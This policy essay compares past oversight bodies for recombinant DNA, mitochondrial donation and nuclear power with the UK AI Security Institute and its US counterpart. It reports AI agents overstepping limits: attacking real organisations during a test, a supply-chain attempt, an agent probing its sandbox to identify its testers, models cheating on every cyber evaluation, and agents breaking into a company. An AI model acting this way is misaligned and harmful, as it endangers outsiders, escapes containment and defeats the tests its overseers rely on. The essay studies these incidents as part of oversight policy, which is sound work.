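In the early 1970s, scientists learned to combine DNA from different species into a form called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried that altered viruses might cause cancer and delayed further experiments. In July 1974, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences recommended that researchers hold off on the riskier experiments. It also asked for a conference and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research.

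NIH created the RAC in October 1974, according to the timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014). That was before the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, to which people often trace the committee. The general approach that came out of Asilomar was that research should go ahead with safeguards suited to the risk of each experiment. NIH held a public meeting in February 1976 and issued detailed guidelines that June.

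Laboratories that took NIH money had to follow the guidelines, and the RAC examined experiments that posed new kinds of risk. Its first members were scientists. NIH later added people from outside science, and in 1978 the government enlarged the committee and reserved some seats for people with knowledge of fields such as law, ethics and public health, but they remained a minority. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, described it as a committee of safety experts drawn mainly from universities, although he objected to its abolition.

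In the 1980s the RAC took on gene therapy, which alters a patient's cells to treat disease. It published a list of points for researchers to address before they experimented on people, but unlike NICE with its threshold, it did not specify which answers would be good enough. The RAC approved its first study in patients in 1988. The approval was controversial because the researchers had been reluctant to provide safety information the RAC wanted. An AI centre that relies on voluntary access could easily have the same dispute with a developer, and it would have less leverage than the RAC had through NIH's control of grants.

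The committee lost power to the FDA, which had decided in 1984 to regulate gene therapy products. Researchers therefore faced two reviews. In 1995 the agencies agreed that the FDA would take over the routine work, and that they would jointly choose the studies that deserved public discussion. A year later the director of NIH proposed abolishing the RAC. It survived, but from 1997 it could only advise, and the FDA alone approved studies.

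In 1999 a volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial, and investigators found several failings in the trial's oversight. NIH then required the RAC to advise on a study before local committees reviewed it. The RAC had lost its power of approval two years before the death, but this does not show that a stronger RAC would have prevented it.

In April 2019 NIH ended all RAC review of individual studies to simplify oversight and end duplicate reporting by researchers (NIH, 2019). In its answers to researchers, NIH also noted that only about 20 per cent of gene therapy studies had gone through public review.

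Supporters of the change thought the committee had finished its job. James Wilson, who edited a gene therapy journal, argued this in an editorial summarised by Medical Xpress (2018). Wilson had also led the university institute that ran the trial in which Gelsinger died, so he knew from experience why oversight was needed but also had some interest in reducing it. *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (2018) opposed the change, recalling that scientists had asked for the committee because they believed a new technology has to earn public trust through openness and expert discussion. The FDA could take over the safety review, but it does much of that work in private, so ending the RAC's reviews removed a public discussion along with the duplicated work.

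NIH renamed the committee NExTRAC and gave it a wider brief on new technologies. That committee has also closed. Its members spent two years working out how communities could take part in NIH-funded research, according to a news story reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, praised their plan at what turned out to be their last meeting. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* describes other advisory panels closing and a sharp fall in open meetings, so NExTRAC's closure probably had little to do with its work.

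### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, contain a little DNA that children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause serious disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' genetic material into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. British law originally did not allow clinics to use this technique in treatment.

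The government asked the HFEA for expert advice on safety, and the authority's panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. HFEA's *Third scientific review* (2014) notes that the panel used unpublished as well as published data. By the third report the panel still had no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but Hansard (2014), the official record of Parliament, shows that it wanted more experiments before anyone treated a patient.

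Ministers asked separately for the public's views. HFEA's *Mitochondria replacement consultation* drew on deliberative workshops, a representative survey, an open questionnaire, public meetings and a group of patients. The HFEA concluded that there was "broad public support", according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *HFEA announces advice to Government on mitochondrial replacement techniques*. (The Nuffield Council, an independent ethics body, had published its own report on the issue before the consultation began.)

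That conclusion required judgement, because the methods measure different things. A survey records what people think with little preparation, while a workshop records what they think after hearing from experts. An open questionnaire mostly attracts people who already care about the subject. The Science Media Centre also appears to list Neva Haites as chair of both the scientific panel and the group that oversaw the consultation. An overlap like this helps the two exercises inform each other, but makes it easier for opponents to claim that the experts controlled the discussion.

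The UK Government cited both the public consultation and the panel's findings when it decided in June 2013 to draft new regulations. It consulted on the draft, and Parliament approved the regulations in February 2015, with the House of Commons voting 382 to 128 in favour.

Parliament then allowed British clinics to use the techniques in principle, but left individual decisions to the HFEA. Parliament did not want clinics to use them until they were "sufficiently safe" (HFEA, 2016), so the authority commissioned a fourth scientific review from an expert panel before it accepted applications. The panel approved their use only in specific circumstances, as the HFEA announced in *UK's independent expert panel recommends "cautious adoption" of mitochondrial donation in treatment*. A clinic now needs a licence for the technique and the HFEA's approval for each patient.

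This division gave each institution a question it was suited to answer. MPs voted on whether the technique was acceptable in principle and did not have to approve individual treatments. The HFEA could turn down a clinic without debating the ethics of the technique again. For AI, Parliament could likewise set the conditions for release in advance, and an evaluation centre could decide whether each model met them.

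The main difficulty with copying this process is that it took more than five years, from the first expert report to the fourth. The law kept the technique out of clinics during that time, so the delay made families wait but put no patient at risk from the technique. But a five-year consultation about AI would leave the public exposed to the risks throughout, unless Parliament restricted releases in the meantime.

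### Why Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission

A 1954 law required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue the nuclear weapons programme, encourage commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, conclude that one agency could not do all three properly. They were historians at the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, so they had some reason to approve of that transfer, but they also credit the AEC with years of conscientious regulation.

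The conflict became public in 1956. A group of electricity companies wanted to build a fast breeder, an advanced type of reactor, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts warned that too little was known to be sure the reactor would be safe there. While the AEC was still considering the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The AEC refused to give the experts' report to the governor of Michigan. It then approved construction by three votes to one, on condition that the group resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. One commissioner who voted in favour admitted that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit so early, but thought waiting might delay a very important programme.

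Staff of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC considered recommending a separate safety regulator. They advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting qualified people. In 1957 Congress instead made the AEC publish the experts' reports and hold public hearings on every reactor application.

These reforms did not stop the AEC from hiding awkward results. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers tested emergency cooling on a model reactor core 9 inches long. About 90 per cent of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the loss of coolant, without reaching the core. The model differed in many ways from a real reactor, whose core was 12 feet long, so the tests did not prove that existing plants were unsafe. But the AEC kept the results from the public, and even from its overseers in Congress, while it looked for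 a quick solution. It had also taken money from safety research on ordinary reactors to develop the fast breeder. When it finally held hearings on emergency cooling, they lasted 135 days, spread over a year and a half.

Stricter rules no longer did much to restore trust. In June 1971 the AEC proposed cutting its limits on radioactive releases from power stations by a factor of about 100, but many critics doubted that it would enforce the new limits.

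On 11 October 1974, President Ford signed the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission, or AEC (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and another agency took over energy research and development. According to the NRC, both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted the change, but for different reasons. Critics thought the AEC was too close to the industry. President Nixon, who had asked for a new agency during the oil crisis, wanted one that would license reactors faster.

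Congress had separated promotion from regulation, but the NRC still both reviewed the safety of reactors and decided whether to license them. The AEC's history is therefore a poor argument against a centre that both tests AI models and decides on their release, but a better one against placing such a centre under officials who also have to help the AI industry grow. Both AISI and CAISI belong to departments with that aim. Separating promotion from regulation does not guarantee safety, though. About half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, four years after the NRC opened.

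### Conditions for joining the two

NICE, the HFEA and the early RAC each controlled something applicants needed (NHS sales, a licence and a research grant, respectively), so none of them had to rely on goodwill to get evidence. The RAC became weaker once the FDA, which had the legal power to approve studies, took over. These cases support giving a hub a legal mandate. The AEC had as strong a mandate as any of them, but its problem was that the same law also required it to promote the industry.

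The evidence for a published decision rule is more mixed. NICE's threshold lets a company work out what it has to change, and lets the public see when ministers relax the standard. The HFEA managed without a numerical threshold, and the RAC managed with a list of points to consider. The AEC had to find "reasonable assurance" that a reactor would pose no "undue risk", and those words were vague enough for it to overrule its own experts. A vague rule seems more dangerous when the decision-maker wants a particular answer. A threshold like NICE's would also be harder to write for AI, because NICE can usually draw on clinical trials, while a tolerance for AI catastrophes would depend on estimates of events nobody has observed.

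NICE's procedure includes a right of appeal, but the AEC is the clearest example of a challenge that changed an institution's behaviour. Environmental groups sued the AEC over its handling of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, and in July 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency was making a mockery of a new environmental law. The AEC's next chairman, James Schlesinger, decided with his colleagues not to appeal, despite protests from electricity companies. He told the industry that the AEC would act as a referee and would not fight the industry's political battles. The groups that won the case were not licence applicants. If only developers could appeal against an AI centre's decisions, appeals would correct excessive caution but not excessive leniency. Appeals played no visible part in the RAC's work or in the decision on mitochondrial donation.

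Secure funding helps an institution last, but does not protect every part of it. Timmins (2016) noted that NICE was almost the only public body Labour created in health and social care to survive with its main role intact. One case is weak evidence about why such bodies last. NICE's Citizens Council still disappeared, and the AEC cut safety research while it spent on the fast breeder reactor. A public panel inside an AI centre would need its own protected budget and a law requiring the centre to consult it.

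## The record of the UK AI Security Institute

Unlike NICE, the HFEA and the early RAC, which could each withhold something that applicants needed, AISI has nothing to withhold. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that only new legislation could change that. AISI is still the closest existing body to the research half of a hub, and by late 2026 it had three years of work to judge it by.

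### Its place in government

AISI exists partly because of the companies it tests. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told him that AI was accelerating at a pace that surprised even them. He announced the institute that November.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. It pays less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it has recruited very well. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, then prime minister. Her dual role gives AISI's findings a quick route to the top of government, but it also makes it easier for opponents to suspect that the science serves a politician's plans.

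AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister, broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates work across government. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* shows that the Cabinet Office also took over responsibility for AI strategy and for getting the public sector to use AI. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government has to "unlock the opportunities" that AI holds for growth. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

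AISI now faces the same conflict that led Congress to break up the AEC, because the ministers who want to spread AI are also responsible for testing it. The conflict is milder at AISI because it doesn't license anything.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up of the department a mistake. It expected coordination to suffer because three departments would now share work that one had done. That criticism concerns technology policy in general, but AISI itself may have gained influence from the move because it now sits closer to the prime minister.

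AISI's funding is hard to determine. The taskforce that preceded it started with £100 million. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last Spending Review. But the new money must also pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the announcement gives no separate figure for AISI.

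AISI gives away much of what it builds. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its software for testing language models, for anyone to use and modify. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. Outsiders can therefore examine AISI's methods and repeat its tests on any model they can access, but they have to trust AISI's results for unreleased models.

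The AI Security Institute (AISI) also funds other people's research. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of its publications, records 60 grants in February 2026 for research on preventing misalignment. AISI and its partners had raised £27 million for this programme. An earlier programme offered academics, companies and civil society groups up to £200,000 each to study how AI affects society's wider systems, and funded 20 projects. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder because that could overstretch its technical staff. But grants let people outside government investigate questions that AISI has no staff to study.

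### Testing by agreement

AISI concentrates on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones in general ability, and it sets its own questions within limits that ministers choose. It gets early access to models through voluntary agreements. It was collaborating with OpenAI and Anthropic by September 2025, and signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and one with Microsoft in May 2026.

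Members of Parliament have tried to find out how well this works. In October 2025, one asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-release tests compulsory. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that AISI worked with developers voluntarily and had tested more than 30 models. Asked later whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their newest models, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to give "a running commentary". In a further answer that April, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, again put the number of models tested at more than 30.

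Developers may have good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model secret, but those reasons are much weaker once the model is on sale. If AISI then published which models it had seen before release, people could notice when a developer had refused access and ask the company about it. Without such a list, a developer that refuses faces almost no consequences.

Even with only voluntary access, AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Narayan told Parliament in April 2026 that its testers also suggest fixes. This helps the developer and the public, but it creates the conflict Jackson and colleagues described between helping a company and auditing it. The conflict does limited damage as long as AISI has no say over releases.

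### From safety to security

In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse of AI, including fraud and the creation of child sexual abuse images. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

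Kyle defended that limit in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*. He said that AISI's staff were not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination, and added, "They are not politicians – nor should they be." He had a point, because nobody elected the testers to define fairness. But they can test whether a model treats job applicants differently by race without defining it. They could report any difference and leave Parliament to judge it, just as they report how often a model completes a cyberattack. A politician's decision to leave the subject out is also a choice about which harms matter.

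Critics thought the new name left out too much. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quotes a sarcastic summary from the technology site The Register, "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", and reports complaints on LinkedIn that safety covers far more than security. Kyle replied that the work would not change. He also wrote in *Letter AI Security Institute* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained part of AISI's work.

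AISI's list of publications mostly supports him. After the name change, its researchers studied what chatbots tell voters, how AI affects workers' productivity, and sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. The list has no post devoted to bias, even from before the change. The change may have a larger effect on what AISI can study later. If a citizens' panel at AISI asked for tests of discrimination, it would run into a limit set by ministers, unless the panel had the power to choose research topics itself.

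On the same day, the department also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. AISI was testing Anthropic's models at the time. A minister who wants a company's investment is in a difficult position when they receive an unwelcome report on its product, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### The access dispute of 2026

In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards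 than ordinary models and was available only to approved partners.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, confirmed in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter and reports that he also said AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He argued that AISI's relationships with developers still let it test models that are big jumps in capability across the industry.

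On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the administration wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before it shared the models with partners.

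That is a reasonable concern if a model can find holes in software faster than defenders can close them. But British hospitals and power companies also run software with holes, and their defenders need the same warning. The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI's test of Astra is consistent with that statement only if the American tests finished first or officials made an exception.

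| Model | Date | What is known of AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | By June 2026 | Had both before release, according to a minister |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September | Tested it before release |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | None at launch, like everyone outside the US |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | In doubt, because of the reported White House request |
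| Gemini 4 Argon | October | Was testing it by 12 October |

The White House then reversed the ban. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) cites The Telegraph's report of the reversal on 11 October. The next day, Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. In *Build machines that serve us*, published in The Tribune, he attributes this to weeks of talks with the US government and the companies, including at the United Nations and at a gathering the King held in Scotland.

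Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, which matches the time between the reports in Politico and The Telegraph. The interruption may have been longer, since Mythos 5.1 had come out 40 days before the reversal. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access. Asked how secure the arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

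A short interruption can still remove most of the value of a test. OpenAI and Anthropic launched three models on 22 September. If AISI had to wait until 11 October to see them, people had already been using them for 19 days. AISI could still report any weakness it found, but too late to help fix it before release.

To prevent this, Parliament could forbid companies to sell a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it, much as EFSA's reviewers must see the evidence before a new pesticide can go on sale in the EU. The law would give a reluctant developer a strong reason to cooperate. It would work less well if the developer's own government forbade it to share the model. An American company would obey Washington and stay out of the British market, and Britain would lose the product as well as the test. The United States had already shown in June that it could cut off foreign users of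 Anthropic's models.

AISI can still test open-weight models without permission, because anyone can download them. In July 2026 it assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with CAISI. It also found that two other open models were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

That delay makes a substantial difference to what models can do. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months ahead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead tasks about 2.8 times as long. A centre confined to open models could therefore study many of the right dangers, but it would usually warn people about abilities that customers of the leading companies already had.

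### An accident during a test

In August 2026 AISI disclosed that, during one of its own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that other people rely on. AISI published a technical report, and an excerpt of its statement in MLex shows that it examined the incident both as a security failure and as a failure of the model to stay within its task.

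AISI had reason to expect trouble. In April its engineers put an agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate it, and tried to hide where it was. The agent still worked out AISI's name, identified one of its staff, and reconstructed part of its recent research. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. Both cases showed that agents under test did things the testers had not planned for, though neither was an attack on outsiders.

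A large testing programme will also eventually encounter rare behaviour. Suppose that uncontained agents attack a real target in 1 run out of 1,000, and that the runs are independent. The chance of at least one attack in 2,000 runs is then 86 per cent (1 − 0.999^2000). If containment stops 99 attacks out of 100, the chance that at least one reaches a real target falls to about 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and real containment failures may be linked, because one misconfigured system can expose many runs at once.

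Whether 2 per cent is low enough depends partly on how much the test might reveal, which AISI's staff are well placed to judge. It also depends on how much risk outsiders should bear for that knowledge. That is itself a decision about risk, and the people the agents targeted had no part in it.

AISI itself found the incident, investigated it and made the repairs. On 1 October it described changes to the security of its frontier evaluations and the work that remained. Three weeks later it published an inquiry into why the model had behaved as it did. It had also tested GPT-6 Astra for similar behaviour in simulations, and found that Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

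AISI deserves credit for this openness, especially as it had just embarrassed itself with a model it held on trust. But a body that urges companies to accept outside checks is in a weak position if it relies mainly on its own staff to judge its own accidents. The RAC offers a closer parallel than any of the AI proposals here, since its task was to decide whether research that might endanger outsiders could go ahead. An AI centre could ask a similar committee, with some members from outside the field, to approve its riskiest kinds of test. The committee could set containment conditions in advance and review them after an accident, without needing to see every run.

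In October Narayan promised procedures for incidents involving AI agents, covering containment and support for the people affected. He cited a case in Australia in which an OpenAI agent had gained access to information on a government website. These procedures should also cover the government's own testers.

### From a warning to a Cabinet committee

AISI's work on cyberattacks and AI research informed a decision by the prime minister in November 2026. The steps leading to that decision show how a finding changes as it moves through government.

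After two models outperformed AISI's trend for cyber abilities in the spring, the institute said it could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of faster progress. According to Help Net Security, it added that the evidence did not show how fast abilities would grow. AISI had been equally careful about policy in December 2025. Its first trends report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

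On 29 November 2026 AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. They thought recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their central judgement. They wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain," that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them if nothing changed. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

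The passages that reached the press assess the evidence and do not recommend a policy, but they give no probability. "Could" and "highly uncertain" fit a 5 per cent chance as well as a 50 per cent one, and a government might reasonably respond very differently to each. Testers may be right not to invent a number for an event that nobody has observed. In that case the prime minister has to decide how much caution an unquantified danger deserves, and he would still have to do so however much more work AISI did first.

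Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter and described it the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He read out the sentence with its hedge, but in the statement his office released, he declared more firmly that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". Because AISI had published the letter, readers could compare it with the statement. The National Academies' 1983 committee had wanted agencies to publish their assessments before making a decision so that people could make this kind of comparison. Here the letter and the decisions came out on the same day, so nobody had time to challenge the science first.

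The Prime Minister's Office announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham would chair. He also promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain led the G20 group of large economies in 2027, with the aim of agreeing a "Manchester Compact". It would rest on four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
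- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

The letter was at most one of several causes. It was dated 29 November, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before. A cyberattack had also forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the previous week, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traces his warning to AISI's research on how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. AISI probably gave him a trustworthy statement of a danger that events had already made politically urgent.

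None of the decisions stopped a release or gave AISI new powers. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, so they could still decline. The third principle would require more than voluntary cooperation, because an expert can't check a company that refuses. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the G20 leaders' meeting in November 2027, but a compact among governments takes time, and the countries that matter most would have to agree to be checked.

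His office also promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. By 30 November, AISI had not published them. It had published its own view of the most urgent technical practices on 12 October, and an international network of testing bodies had met in Seoul in July to work on good practice in evaluation. This work could form the basis of a standard, but it does not bind any government or company.

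The public would gain information from the second principle and reassurance from the fourth. None of the four principles gives people a say in how much risk to accept. Burnham thought that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. That is a defensible view of who should decide, but voters had few ways to influence a compact that diplomats would negotiate.

### What critics want it to become

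Some critics want AISI to be a regulator. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The LabourList opinion article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that more than a year later the government had not introduced a bill. It proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, and argued that AISI's technical expertise made it a good choice to enforce the ban.

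In April 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the government's alternative was for existing regulators to govern nearly all AI where people use it, because it has so many uses, while AISI builds up evidence and helps companies make their models safer. This works well for a medical device or a hiring tool, because a regulator already knows the field, but less well for a model that helps somebody attack a network. Attackers do not seek regulatory approval, and the best chance to prevent the harm is earlier, with the developer.

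Making AISI a regulator would also put at risk the access that companies give it voluntarily, as opponents of a hub warn. Parliament would have to give it legal powers before the companies stopped cooperating.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face. By September, Chi Onwurah, the member of Parliament who chairs the science committee, had written to Narayan to ask whether the government still considered voluntary commitments sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

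She also objected to Matt Clifford's conflict of interest. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of ARIA, the state agency for ambitious research. ARIA is separate from AISI, but companies that hire former advisers learn how officials think and whom to call, and few experts in this small field lack such ties.

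After Burnham's warning in November, Stuart Harvey, the chief executive of a data company, told ITPro that companies were unlikely to open up voluntarily and that Britain should consider making transparency "a condition of operating here". That would amount to the market-access power discussed above, and it would have the same weakness if Washington objected.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead conclude from the access dispute that AISI should depend less on seeing models early. They propose that it help build a British industry of private AI evaluators by developing Inspect into a common standard and helping government departments decide what evaluations to buy. The UK Accreditation Service, a separate body, would certify the firms. They also want AISI to work with ARIA on research into verification and into ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. They think AISI could be an honest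 broker on these subjects because Britain is not one of the two AI superpowers.

Such work could continue under a ban on sharing models, and many independent evaluators would be harder to capture than one. But the paper also presents the industry as a likely source of growth, citing a government estimate that it could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An AISI that promoted British evaluation firms and also advised on the standards they had to meet would, like the AEC, have two duties that could conflict. The paper acknowledges that ministers would first have to widen AISI's remit. Ministers have so far put most of their effort into the existing approach, and Narayan's October speech concentrated on keeping pre-release access to powerful models.

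### How the public has taken part

Members of the public have taken part in AISI's work mainly as research subjects. In 2024 AISI studied whether people want AI systems to behave more like humans. Its researchers later ran large experiments on how chatbots persuade people. In June 2026 they published a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI, based on how real users ask them.

The 2024 study comes closest to public input, because it asked people what they wanted rather than how they reacted. It could help AISI or a developer choose sensible rules for chatbots. But answering its questions gave participants no influence over what AISI studies next, and nobody was obliged to reply to them. AISI's list of publications includes no public consultation on which risks to test for or how much risk to tolerate.

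Organised groups have been a little more involved. Civil society organisations could apply for grants, and the Collective Intelligence Project helped with early work on societal effects. In 2024, AISI invited companies and researchers to a conference on the frameworks that companies use to manage frontier AI risks. Developers set out the risks they will accept in those frameworks, and a panel of citizens could have discussed these at the conference.

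Other people have to rely on Parliament, and that has been slow. In July 2026 the House of Commons committee on business and trade asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. According to *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), AISI took almost two months to respond and then suggested a date when members would be away. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, told de Zoete, "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". AISI had spent part of that summer dealing with its own incident, which may explain the delay. A public panel would need its own staff, because the testers will be busiest when people most want answers from them.

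## How the United States, the European Union and the United Nations divide the work

Britain put AISI in the same department as its AI strategy but gave the institute no power over companies. In the United States, a small civilian centre tests models, while the White House and the security agencies decide what to do about them. The European Union has one office that can test models and support restrictions and fines. The United Nations keeps its scientists and its political discussion in separate bodies.

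### The American testing centre

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI. In late September 2026 Trump told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

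NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's duties. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified tests for risks to national security, and examines foreign models for back doors and other hidden behaviour. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Loss of control is not among the examples, although AI agents had already broken into real companies' systems before the centre was renamed.

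The centre also has a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty can conflict with its testing. If the centre finds that an American model is dangerous, it gives other countries a reason to regulate the model, and then has to argue against that regulation.

CAISI has had good access to models. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, adding to its existing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure what an attacker could do after defeating those safeguards. Experts from other agencies could take part, and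 some testing could be classified.

The US centre, CAISI, is short of money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding at about $15 million, counting a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer estimates that Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* counts only the $10 million, about an eighth of the British budget. Both comparisons imply that AISI has roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

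CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the head of NIST was still doing the job in addition to his own. A director whom the White House can remove within a week has good reason to avoid unwelcome findings. The director of the OTA, by contrast, had a six-year term and answered to a board split evenly between the parties.

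### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the lead in testing to agencies outside the Commerce Department. The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is only consulted.

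Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose those partners, which may include operators of critical infrastructure. The public release may therefore come well after the government's 30 days. If a developer gave the government 30 days and the partners another 30, defenders would have two months to repair their software before the public release.

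The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for new models. Under it, a developer can refuse access and can release a model even if it worries the NSA. The American AI Security Act would change that.

The public can't easily tell how the scheme works. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, pointed out that classification may limit transparency and let the government widen or narrow its reviews without public notice or consultation. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the voluntary framework in August and planned to discuss it with companies, but an official gave no details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

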